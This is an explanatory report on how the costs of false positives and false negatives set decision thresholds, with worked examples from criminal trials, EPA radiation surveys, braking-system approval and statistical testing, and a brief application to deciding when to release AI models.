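# False positives, false negatives and their costs: how error thresholds are set in law, engineering and AI safety

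## The two kinds of error

A false positive is a finding that something is present when it is absent, and a false negative is a finding that it is absent when it is present. Anyone who must answer yes or no on incomplete evidence risks both. The two errors seldom do equal harm, which is a large part of why courts, engineers and drug regulators require such different amounts of evidence before they act. Companies deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release have the same problem.

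A jury in a robbery trial must convict or acquit without knowing whether the defendant did it. A safety board reviewing test results for a new train-braking system must hold it back or release it without knowing whether the brakes have a dangerous fault. With two possible truths and two possible decisions, each case has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Criminal verdict | Release of a safety-critical system |
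|---|---|---|
| True positive | Conviction of a guilty person | Holding back a dangerous system |
| False positive | Conviction of an innocent person | Holding back a safe system |
| False negative | Acquittal of a guilty person | Release of a dangerous system |
| True negative | Acquittal of an innocent person | Release of a safe system |

In this report, a "positive" is a finding of guilt or danger, much as a positive medical test points to disease. But usage varies, and an engineer hoping to ship the brakes might call a clearance the positive result, which would reverse every label in the table.

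Criminal courts have traditionally treated the false positive, convicting an innocent person, as the worse error. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In a safety clearance, the false negative is usually worse. Holding back sound brakes delays their release by some months and loses sales, while releasing faulty ones may kill passengers. But delay can also kill if the old brakes still in service are worse than the new ones.

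Neyman and Pearson themselves compared the two kinds of error to those of a court in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), one of the founding papers of modern statistical testing. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a panel of judges should need to convict, and asked whether convicting an innocent man is more serious than acquitting a guilty one. They answered that this depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and on current ethical views about punishment. Mathematics could be used to find how to control and minimise the risk of each error, but they left the investigator to decide how to balance the two.

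### Type I and Type II error

Statisticians also classify errors as Type I or Type II. A statistical test begins from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. These types have no fixed correspondence to false positives and false negatives. The significance level, α, is the highest Type I error rate that the test's designer allows, often 5%.

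Which mistake is a Type I error and which is a Type II error depends on the null. In an ordinary trial of whether a drug works, the null is "no effect", so wrongly rejecting it, a Type I error, clears a useless drug. That is a false negative in the sense of the table above, though most medical statisticians would call it a false positive, because for them the positive finding is that the drug works. If the researchers also test whether the drug damages the liver, and again take "no effect" as the null, "no effect" means "safe", and wrongly rejecting it condemns a harmless drug. If the regulator instead starts from "unsafe", say from the claim that the drug injures more than one patient in a thousand, the labels swap again, and a Type I error clears an unsafe drug.

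| Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| The drug does not work | Clearing a useless drug (false negative) | Blocking a useful drug (false positive) |
| The drug is safe for the liver | Blocking a harmless drug (false positive) | Clearing a harmful drug (false negative) |
| The drug is unsafe for the liver | Clearing a harmful drug (false negative) | Blocking a harmless drug (false positive) |

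Nothing about the drug or the patients differs between the last two rows. The only change is in which claim stands by default.

In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) gave a rule for choosing which hypothesis to test. The tester decides which error is more important to avoid, calls it the error of the first kind, and tests the hypothesis whose wrongful rejection would be that error. His example was a chemical meant for food or cosmetics, which experimenters give to mice to learn whether it causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid a false finding that it does, and so may well test the hypothesis "not carcinogenic". The future user will test "carcinogenic", and will hope that the probability of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis is very small. Neyman acknowledged that the ranking of the errors is subjective. A reader can therefore learn little about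 safety from a Type I error rate of 5% without also knowing the null hypothesis.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) instructions for clearing equipment that may be radioactive allow for either null hypothesis. Under Scenario A in EPA's *Develop a Survey Design* (2015), the null is that radioactivity is at or above the action level, the limit used to decide what happens to the equipment. A Type I error then releases contaminated equipment. A Type II error fails clean equipment, which EPA (2015) warns is more common when a survey lacks statistical power, meaning it has too small a chance of rejecting a false null. Under Scenario B, the null is that radioactivity is at or below the limit, so the two errors swap labels. Planners must assess the consequences of both errors for their own project, since wrongly deciding that equipment is below the limit may raise health and ecological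 risks, while the opposite mistake may raise economic and social ones. EPA (2025) reports that the agency's Science Advisory Board supported including Scenario B in the companion manual on surveying sites.

Two cautions in the equipment manual apply well beyond radiation. The first is that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, since there may have been too little data. The second is that an error rate means little unless the level of contamination is stated, since a surveyor will miss a trace just over the limit far more often than a gross excess. The planners therefore set the tolerable Type I rate at the action level and the tolerable Type II rate at a second level, the discrimination limit, which they choose so that surveyors can reliably distinguish the two by measurement. In Scenario B the discrimination limit lies above the action level, and EPA has the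 planners negotiate it with the regulator because it determines how thorough the survey must be. Brakes can likewise be slightly or badly defective, although the four-outcome table classes them only as "safe" or "dangerous".

### Probability, odds and expected cost

A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.8 is reporting a degree of belief. She is as confident of guilt as she would be of drawing a white ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are white, and she assigns the remaining 0.2 to innocence. Not every statistician accepts this use of "probability". Neyman was a frequentist, for whom probabilities are long-run relative frequencies, and he quoted with sympathy the mathematician Richard von Mises's remark that probability theory has nothing to do with how likely Germany is to go to war with Liberia again. But whether this defendant is guilty, or this braking system dangerous,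 is also a one-off question. Someone who wants a probability for it has to accept a degree of belief, preferably one that takes account of known frequencies.

The most useful of those frequencies is the base rate, the share of judged cases that are guilty or dangerous. Suppose the safety board judges 1,000 systems and 20 of them are dangerous. The base rate is 20 / 1,000 = 2%.

Odds express the same probability as a ratio, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. Here the odds of danger are 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49, or 1 to 49.

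The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of that evidence if the case is guilty or dangerous, divided by its probability if the case is not. If the board's test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, stresses that only the ratio matters. Evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 benign ones has a ratio of 10, so it is strong evidence of harm. Evidence that appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases and 4 in 5 benign ones has a ratio of 0.25, so it favours innocence, even though it is 20 times as common in harmful cases as the first kind.

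Odds are convenient because, by Bayes' theorem, the odds after new evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 9, from 1 to 49 up to 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9 / (9 + 49), or about 15.5%. Counting the systems directly gives the same result. The test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous systems and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so 18 of the 116 flagged systems are dangerous. Most flagged systems are safe, even though the test is fairly good. Kaplow warns against the mistake of multiplying probabilities, rather than odds, by the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half cuts the odds from 1 to 3 down to 1 to 6, but the probability falls only from 25% to about 14%.

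The expected cost of a decision accounts for harm by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose releasing a dangerous system costs 1,000 units, holding back a safe one costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing a flagged system then has an expected cost of 0.155 × 1,000 = 155, while holding it back has an expected cost of 0.845 × 10, or about 8.5. The board should therefore hold back every flagged system, even though more than five in six of them are safe. For an unflagged system, release has the lower expected cost, about 2.3 compared with about 10 for holding it back, because only 2 of those 884 systems are dangerous.

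Kaplow weighs the costs of both errors in decisions about future conduct, such as approving drugs and licensing nuclear power plants. The probability of harm at which refusal becomes a better choice than release depends on the ratio of the two costs. Putting both costs on one scale is the contestable part, because it requires weighing deaths against months of delay, and testing cannot determine their relative weight.

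### Error rates, error counts and single verdicts

The claim that a court "convicts the innocent 5% of the time" could mean several things, including that it convicts 5% of innocent defendants or that 5% of its convictions are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people stand trial, 800 of them guilty, and that the court convicts 5% of the innocent and acquits 20% of the guilty. It then convicts 10 of the 200 innocent defendants (the false positives) and 640 of the 800 guilty ones. The false positive rate is 10 / 200 = 5%, but the share of convictions that are wrong is 10 / 650, or about 1.5%.

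Suppose the police become careless, so that only 200 of the 1,000 defendants are guilty. The court's two error rates are unchanged, with a false positive rate of 5%, but it now convicts 40 innocent people along with 160 guilty ones. The number of innocent people convicted has quadrupled, and the probability that a conviction is wrong has risen to 40 / 200 = 20%.

People often confuse the probability of conviction given innocence, here 5%, with the probability of innocence given conviction, here 20%. Kaplow regards the parallel distinction between the probability of the evidence given a harmful act and the probability of a harmful act given the evidence as central to understanding legal decision rules. Converting one to the other requires the base rate, which nobody observes in a real court.

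Neyman and Pearson made a similar point about their own tests. They offered a rule of behaviour that rejects true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times over the long run. Such a rule, they wrote, "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case" the hypothesis is true. Neyman argued that the long run can be a mixed sequence of problems, from astronomy to highway traffic, and that the overall frequency of first-kind errors will be close to the average of the significance levels the researchers chose. That holds among the tests whose null is true, and it describes the sequence rather than any single test. A legislator designing a court system may care mainly about the rate or count of errors, but a prisoner asking for an appeal wants to know the probability that his own conviction is wrong, which depends on the evidence in his case and on what sort of people come to trial.

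The safety board can also err in the opposite direction. Its test misses 10% of dangerous systems, yet only 2 of the 884 systems it clears are dangerous, about 0.2%. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the smaller figure, but it is small mostly because dangerous systems were rare. If 200 of the next 1,000 systems were dangerous, the same test would clear 20 of them along with 720 safe ones. The share of dangerous systems among those cleared would then be 2.7%.

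## How the costs of the errors set a decision threshold

The safety board in the braking example did best to hold back every flagged system, even though most of them were safe, because releasing them had the higher expected cost. For any pair of costs, the same comparison gives a decision threshold, which is the single probability of danger at which the better decision changes.

Let p be the probability that the case is guilty or dangerous, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. "Acting" means acting against the person or thing judged, by convicting the defendant or holding back the system. It is a mistake only if the case is innocent or safe, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Not acting is a mistake only if the case is guilty or dangerous, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative. Acting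 is the better choice when

p × (cost of a false negative) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive).

Now divide both sides by the cost of a false positive, and write L for the cost ratio, the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. The condition becomes p × L > 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + L) > 1, and therefore

p > 1 / (1 + L).

| Cost ratio L | Which error is worse | Act when p exceeds |
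|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | A false positive costs ten times as much | 10/11, about 91% |
| 1 | Neither | 1/2, or 50% |
| 100 | A false negative costs a hundred times as much | 1/101, about 1% |

The board's costs were 1,000 units for releasing a dangerous system and 10 for holding back a safe one, so the cost ratio L was 100 and the threshold was about 1%. Flagged systems had a 15.5% probability of being dangerous, well above the threshold, while unflagged systems were below it at about 0.2%.

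The board did not need a precise value of L. Holding back a flagged system is better if L is above about 5.4, because the odds that such a system is safe are 98 to 18. Releasing an unflagged system is better if L is below 441, because those odds are 882 to 2. Two board members who put L at 10 and at 400 would disagree strongly about the value of a life or a month's delay, but they would vote the same way on every system. The exact ratio matters only for cases whose probability is close to the threshold.

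The American law professor John Kaplan applied this rule to trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process", which later writers usually take as their starting point. Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out the derivation. Kaplan wrote Di for the disutility, or badness, of convicting an innocent person and Dg for the disutility of acquitting a guilty one, and concluded that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). His ratio Dg/Di is L, and the higher it is, the lower the standard of proof should be (Koppl, 2018). For a juror who thinks a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Ligertwood calculates a threshold of 10/11, which he suggests may be about what "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. For a juror who thinks the two equally bad, he gets 1/2.

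### The rule as a demand on the evidence

The threshold applies to the probability of danger after all the evidence is in. It is often more useful to know how strong the evidence has to be. A probability above 1 / (1 + L) is the same thing as odds above 1 / L, and the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. One should therefore act when

likelihood ratio > (prior odds that the case is safe) / L.

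If 2% of braking systems are dangerous, the prior odds that a system is safe are 49 to 1. If 20% are dangerous, the odds are 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio needed to justify holding a system back is then as follows.

| Base rate of danger | L = 1/10 | L = 1 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 0.04 |

A flag from the board's test has a likelihood ratio of 9. When L is 100, that is enough at either base rate. When L is 1, it is enough only at the base rate where a fifth of systems are dangerous, and when L is 1/10, it is not enough at either.

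When the required ratio is below 1, a board with no test should hold back every system. Having no evidence is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1, which exceeds the required 0.49, and the base rate of 2% is already above the threshold of 1%. A flag therefore doesn't change the decision, and the test is useful only because it can clear systems. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, which is low enough to justify release. When L is high and danger is not very rare, anyone who wants a system released needs evidence that it is safe.

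Kaplow derives the same condition for decisions about future conduct by comparing the gain from prohibiting a harmful act with the loss from prohibiting a benign one. In one of his examples, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient does not have an illness, and the test results are completely uninformative, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Treatment would save the life of a patient who had the illness, and that gain is a hundred times the loss from treating a healthy patient. The required likelihood ratio is 4/100, or 0.04, so the doctor should treat. In another example, an activity is 80% likely to be harmful, but the loss from wrongly prohibiting it is a hundred times the gain from rightly prohibiting it. The required ratio is 25, so even strong evidence of harm, with a ratio of 10, is not enough to justify prohibiting it. That evidence raises the probability of harm to about 98%, which is below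 the threshold of 99%.

Kaplow concludes that a regulator who asked only whether harm was more likely than not would in effect be assuming that the gain and the loss were equal, when they may differ by orders of magnitude. He limits the formula above to decisions that affect only the conduct being judged. A court's threshold also influences how many people commit crimes, and the formula leaves that out.

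### Giving correct decisions a value

So far correct decisions have counted for nothing. That is a strong assumption in a criminal trial, since many people think that convicting a guilty person does positive good. The general rule gives each of the four outcomes its own value. Write V(TP) for the value of a true positive, such as convicting a guilty person, and V(FP), V(FN) and V(TN) for the other three. Acting has the higher expected value when

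p × V(TP) + (1 − p) × V(FP) > p × V(FN) + (1 − p) × V(TN).

Collecting the terms in p and those in 1 − p gives

p × [V(TP) − V(FN)] > (1 − p) × [V(TN) − V(FP)].

The bracket on the left is what acting gains if the case is guilty or dangerous, and the bracket on the right is what it loses if the case is innocent or safe. They are Kaplow's gain and loss. If both are positive, one should act when

p > [V(TN) − V(FP)] / {[V(TN) − V(FP)] + [V(TP) − V(FN)]}.

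This is the simple formula again, but L is now the gain divided by the loss. If convicting an innocent person is worth −10 and acquitting a guilty one is worth −1, the threshold depends on the values of the two correct verdicts.

| Value of convicting the guilty | Value of acquitting the innocent | Convict when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10/11, about 91% |
| 5 | 0 | 10/16, about 63% |
| 9 | 0 | 10/20, or 50% |
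| 0 | 5 | 15/16, about 94% |
| 1 | 10 | 20/22, about 91% |

A juror can thus believe that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal and still have good reason to convict at a 63% probability of guilt. The threshold returns to 91% in the special case in the last row, where convicting a guilty defendant is exactly as good as acquitting them would be bad, and acquitting an innocent defendant is exactly as good as convicting them would be bad.

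Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, criticises Kaplan and his successors for reducing the four outcomes of a trial to the two errors. He points out that they can do this by assuming that correct verdicts have either no value or exactly the opposite value to the errors. Kaplan did it for convenience, because he thought the problem "more easily phrased in terms of avoiding certain consequences" than of achieving others.

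The criticism is right about how people use the formula, but the formula itself is correct if Dg means how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict him, and Di means how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit him. The simple rule and the four-value rule are then identical. The mistake is to ask only how bad each error is and put the answer, such as "ten to one", straight into the formula, which leaves out the values of the correct outcomes. For the brakes, this omission hardly matters. If holding back a dangerous system also causes a loss of 10 units through delay, the gain from acting falls from 1,000 to 990, and the threshold rises from 0.99% to 1%.

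The same four values can be used to rank whole policies. Cullerne Bown imagines two policies for trying the same 10,158 people, 1,860 of them guilty. The first convicts 560 of the guilty and 385 of the innocent, and the second convicts 288 of the guilty and 101 of the innocent. He considers the lack of a rule for choosing between such results the law's most fundamental difficulty. For a rule, he borrows the F-measure, which Cornelis van Rijsbergen derived in 1974 for information retrieval, the discipline behind search engines. The four values also provide a rule. Choosing the first policy adds 272 correct convictions and 284 wrongful ones. If a wrongful conviction is valued at −10 and a wrongful acquittal at −1, as before, and a correct acquittal at 0, the first policy is better only if a correct conviction is valued above about 9.4. People have not agreed on what these values should be.

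Decision theorists measure a person's values by asking about gambles. They assign 1 to the best outcome, say convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent one. They then ask a juror to consider a gamble between these two outcomes and say what chance of the best one would make the gamble as good to her as the certain acquittal of an innocent person. If she answers 90%, that acquittal is worth 0.9 to her. If she similarly values acquitting a guilty person at 0.6, her threshold for convicting is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. A second juror might rank the four outcomes in the same order but value the two acquittals at 0.95 and 0.9. His threshold would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.1), or about 90%.

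Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, find that legal scholars disagree significantly about both the values of the four outcomes and the equations for combining them. They also reject the common belief that every plausible set of values leads to a very high standard of proof. The example of the two jurors above supports their argument, since neither juror holds an eccentric view.

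Another problem is who should choose the values, and whether they may vary from one defendant to the next. Ligertwood imagines a man on trial for burglary during a spate of break-ins. If he has been committing all of them, acquitting him would do great harm. He has a bad record, no job and no family responsibilities, so a jury might think that convicting him wrongly would do little harm and might even deter the real burglar. The formula would then let it convict on slight evidence. Ligertwood objects that the law has never allowed juries to do this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* (2012), a set of teaching notes on Kaplan's article, suggests that Kaplan was inconsistent on this point. He wanted jurors to know about any mandatory minimum sentence because it bears on their expected costs, but he approved of keeping a defendant's criminal record from them, although it bears on those costs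 too.

The notes also warn that a case-by-case calculation could favour convicting a man known to be innocent. This happens in the four-value formula if someone values convicting an innocent man above acquitting him, perhaps because it would calm a frightened town. The loss from acting is then negative, and conviction has the higher expected value even at p = 0. The formula allows such values, but a legislature can rule them out by fixing the threshold for whole classes of case and leaving juries to judge only the facts, which is roughly how criminal courts work.

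### Why high stakes alone do not move the threshold

If both errors become ten times as costly, L stays the same and so does the threshold. The gravity of a decision therefore doesn't by itself call for a strict standard of proof, though people often say it does. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against the usual justification for the criminal standard, which is that a conviction has such serious consequences. He replies that when the crime is serious, a mistaken acquittal has serious consequences too.

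Kaplow shows that the point also holds in a more complicated model, in which the threshold affects how many people commit harmful acts and how many avoid lawful ones for fear of punishment. If the social harm, the private benefits of both kinds of act and the sanction all rise tenfold, the best threshold stays the same. If only the harm rises, the best threshold falls. He contrasts this result with the English judge Lord Denning's view that the more serious the crime, the clearer the proof should be. He also criticises the US Supreme Court for relying heavily in *In re Winship* (1970) on what an innocent defendant stands to lose, without asking whether society's stake in avoiding mistaken acquittals might be just as large.

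Suppose a wrongful conviction for theft does 10 units of harm and a wrongful acquittal does 1, so the threshold for conviction is 91%. For murder the two harms might be 1,000 and 100, and the threshold would still be 91% because the ratio is the same. If wrongly acquitting a murderer does 500 units of harm instead, the threshold falls to 67%. If it does only 20, because most murderers would never kill again, the threshold rises to 98%. Someone who wants stricter proof for murder than for theft therefore has to argue that the harm of punishing an innocent person grows faster with the gravity of the crime than the harm of freeing a guilty one. That may well be true where the punishment is death, but the gravity of the crime alone does not establish it.

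Kaplow calls it absurd to decide on surgery by a maxim such as "it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one who did not need it", because a doctor has to consider how much the operation would help patients who have the disease and how much it would harm those who do not. Similarly, a more capable AI model may do more harm if it is dangerous and more good if it is safe, so its greater capability does not by itself show that developers should demand a lower probability of danger before releasing it.

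High stakes justify spending more on evidence. Holding back a flagged braking system has an expected cost of about 8.5 units, so the board should not pay 20 units for a further test, even a perfect one. If both errors cost ten times as much, the expected cost rises to about 85 units, and a perfect test is well worth 20.

### Do costs belong in accepting a hypothesis?

The costs of errors should clearly affect the decision to convict a defendant or release a braking system. Philosophers of science disagree about whether they should also affect a scientist's earlier decision whether to accept the hypothesis that the brakes are safe. The dispute concerns "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had earlier tried to protect science from cultural bias by separating the discovery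 of ideas from their justification, which was to rest on reason and evidence alone.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that justification could not be kept free of values. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, they should demand high confidence, because a mistake could kill people. They could reasonably accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. This applies the threshold formula to belief, with a different L for drugs than for buckles.

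Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher and decision theorist, replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and leave each user to decide what to do with it. He agreed that scientists must make value judgements if they accept and reject hypotheses, but denied that accepting and rejecting them is a scientist's job. People use the same hypothesis in many decisions with different costs, so no single threshold for accepting it can suit all of them.

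Suppose an engineer finds a 3% probability that a braking system is dangerous. The manager of a freight yard, where L is 10, has a threshold of about 9% and should install it, but the operator of a passenger line, where L is 100, has a threshold of about 1% and should not. If the engineer reports only that the system is "safe" or "unsafe", she misleads one of them. If she reports the 3%, each can compare it with their own threshold. This part of Jeffrey's reply is sound, and it gives experts a good reason to report probabilities whenever they can. Rudner's argument still holds for anyone who has to answer yes or no, such as a laboratory that certifies batches of a drug, because certifying a batch is itself a way of acting on the hypothesis.

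Rudner had anticipated this reply in his original paper. He argued that setting the probability at 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which again requires a value judgement. As a point of logic, this is weak. Someone can be 97% confident that the brakes are safe without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. And if every probability did require accepting such a hypothesis, judging whether the evidence for it was strong enough would require another probability, and so on without end.

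Heather Douglas's "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) gives a more modest version of his answer that is much harder to rebut. It looks at choices that scientists make during a study, before they have any probability to report. Its main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory rats. The researchers had to choose a significance level. Pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous changes on slides of rat liver were cancerous, and experts who read the same slides reached different counts. To extrapolate from the high doses given to rats to the low doses that people receive, analysts had to choose between a model with a safe dose and one without. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely and the other less likely. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer, for example, will raise more false alarms about the chemical but miss less real danger.

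A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the pathologist should report a probability for each slide, and that the analyst should run both models and weight the results. They should do this where they can, and it greatly weakens Douglas's examples. But a study involves too many such judgements, from which animals to exclude to which instrument readings to discard, for anyone to attach a probability to each and carry them all through to the final figure. Researchers therefore have to treat some doubtful matters as settled, and in doing so they can reasonably consider what would happen if they were wrong.

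Letting costs influence a study's findings can also lead a decision-maker to count the same cost twice. Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence puts the probability that a chemical is dangerous at 0.5%, and the regulator, using a cost ratio L of 100, acts above 1%. A cautious pathologist calls all the borderline slides cancerous, which makes the likelihood ratio four times as high as it should be. The reported probability rises to about 2%, and the regulator bans a chemical that it should have allowed under its own cost ratio. This has the same effect as raising L to 400, which nobody chose to do. The regulator can correct for this only if the pathologist discloses how she classified the borderline slides. Preferably, she also reports the result of classifying them the other way.

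## The trade-off between the two error rates

As long as the cautious pathologist has only the same slides, she cannot reduce her false positives without increasing her false negatives, or the reverse. The same is true of anyone who already makes the best use of a fixed body of evidence.

Suppose the safety board adopts a new test that scores each braking system, with higher scores suggesting danger. The scores of safe systems form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The scores of dangerous systems form a bell curve of the same shape centred on 2. The curves overlap, and a score of 1 is equally common in both groups. Kaplow uses a similar pair of curves to show the strength of legal evidence. He takes them from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar.

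The board chooses a cutoff and holds back every system that scores above it. Dangerous systems that score below the cutoff are false negatives, or misses, and safe systems that score above it are false positives, or false alarms.

| Cutoff | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 36% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.72 | 10% | 24% |
| −0.33 | 1% | 63% |
| −1.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

Each further cut in misses holds back more safe systems for every dangerous one it catches. If the board judges 1,000 systems, 20 of them dangerous, cutting misses from 10% to 1% catches an average of 1.8 more dangerous systems and holds back 384 more safe ones. At the board's costs of 1,000 units for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, that saves 1,800 units in misses but adds 3,840 in false alarms. Cutting misses again, to 0.1%, catches an average of about 0.2 more dangerous systems and holds back another 230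 safe ones.

Only better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart, can lower both error rates together. If the curves were four standard deviations apart, a 1% miss rate would come with a false-alarm rate under 5%.

### The error curve

The error curve shows the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of dangerous systems caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis. Each cutoff gives one point. At a very high cutoff, the board holds back nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the cutoff falls, the curve climbs steeply to 64% caught at 5% false alarms and 84% caught at 16%. It then flattens, reaching 99% caught at 63% false alarms, and ends in the top right corner, where the board holds back everything.

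The curve for a worthless test is a straight diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because at any cutoff the test holds back the same share of safe systems as of dangerous ones. A perfect test reaches the top left corner. Statisticians often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous system scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) gives an area of 0.92 for bell curves two standard deviations apart and 0.56 for bell curves only 0.2 standard deviations apart, which is barely better than a coin toss, at 0.5.

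The slope of the curve at any cutoff is the likelihood ratio of a score at that cutoff, which is the height of the dangerous bell curve there divided by the height of the safe one. In the board's case, the ratio is 3.6 at a score of 1.64, 1 at a score of 1, and 0.07 at −0.33. The curve flattens because lowering the cutoff adds scores that are increasingly weak evidence of danger.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

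The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from the two statisticians' 1933 paper, limits how far a board can improve on these figures by choosing a better rule. If the board knows exactly how often each result occurs among safe systems and among dangerous ones, no rule with the same false alarm rate misses fewer dangerous systems than acting whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value k. The board picks k to produce the false alarm rate it wants.

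To see why, suppose a rival rule flags some results with a likelihood ratio of 2 and clears others with a ratio of 5. The board could pick a batch of each kind that accounts for 1% of safe systems. The first batch would then account for 2% of dangerous systems and the second for 5%. Flagging the second batch instead of the first would leave false alarms unchanged and reduce misses by three percentage points. The board could repeat such swaps until every flagged result had a ratio at least as high as every cleared one, which amounts to using a cutoff on the likelihood ratio.

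Because the two bell curves have the same spread, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a cutoff on the score works as well as a cutoff on the ratio. If the scores of dangerous systems were more spread out than those of safe systems, very low scores would also indicate danger, and the best rule would flag both very low and very high scores.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The lemma identifies the best available curve but leaves open which point on it to choose. That depends on the costs and the base rate, which together set the likelihood ratio needed for action, the prior odds of safety divided by L. The best cutoff is the score with exactly that likelihood ratio, and the best point on the error curve is the one where the slope has that value. Kaivanto and Kwon derive the same condition by minimising expected cost. For the board's two bell curves it becomes

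best cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln(prior odds of safety / L),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Base rate of danger | L | Best cutoff | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.95 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.64 | 26% | 9% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.69 | 5% | 38% |
| 20% | 100 | −0.61 | 73% | 0.5% |

If a miss were no worse than a false alarm and only one system in fifty were dangerous, any policy stricter than one that missed 83% of dangerous systems would do more harm than good, even though a board that missed that many would look negligent. The base rate and L affect the cutoff only through the prior odds that a system is safe, divided by L, so raising the base rate from 2% to 20% has the same effect as making L about twelve times as large. Because the cutoff depends on the logarithm of L, each tenfold increase in L lowers it by the same amount, about 1.15 standard deviations.

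When the evidence is very weak, following the formula can mean ignoring it. With curves only 0.2 standard deviations apart, a base rate of 2% and an L of 100, the board holds back 99.97% of safe systems under the best rule. Kaivanto and Kwon think that the precautionary principle serves as a rule of thumb for such cases, leading to the same decision without the calculation. They mean the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

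### Why a fixed 5% level ignores the costs

Researchers in many sciences instead choose their point on the curve by setting the significance level at 5%, whatever the subject, and accepting the miss rate that follows. If the board did this with "safe" as its null hypothesis, it would use the cutoff of 1.64 and miss 36% of dangerous systems.

Kaivanto and Kwon trace the 5% figure to the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1925 that it was "convenient" to draw the line at 1 in 20. To save space, his influential tables gave only a few levels, including 5%. By 1950 even Neyman was describing the "ordinary procedure" as fixing a small number arbitrarily. Still, the convention gives readers a common standard and makes it harder for an investigator to choose a threshold that produces the answer she wants.

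The problem with the 5% rule is that it does not depend on L or the base rate. The likelihood ratio at the 5% cutoff is 3.6, so this cutoff is best only when the prior odds of safety divided by L equal 3.6. That requires an L of about 13 if 2% of systems are dangerous, and about 1 if 20% are. At the board's L of 100 and a base rate of 2%, the 5% rule costs about 7,700 units per 1,000 systems, while the best cutoff costs about 4,300. If the board had taken "dangerous" as its null, the same 5% would have meant 5% misses and 36% false alarms, at a cost of about 4,500. That cost is close to the lowest possible only because the reversed rule happens to suit this L and base rate.

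*Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof, and Statistical Significance* (Burtis, Gelbach and Kobayashi, 2017) compares fixed significance levels with legal standards of proof as ways of balancing the costs of error, and finds that the two are generally inconsistent. The bell curves show how they can conflict in either direction. If a court starts from even odds and asks only whether danger is more likely than not, any likelihood ratio above 1 is enough to find danger.

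| Distance between the curves | Score | Significant at 5%? | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1.5 | No | 1.87 | 65% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.8 | Yes | 0.45 | 31% |

With the weak test, a 5% rule rejects evidence that should satisfy the court. With the strong test, it classifies a system as dangerous on evidence that favours its safety, because a score of 1.8 is rare among safe systems but even rarer among dangerous ones.

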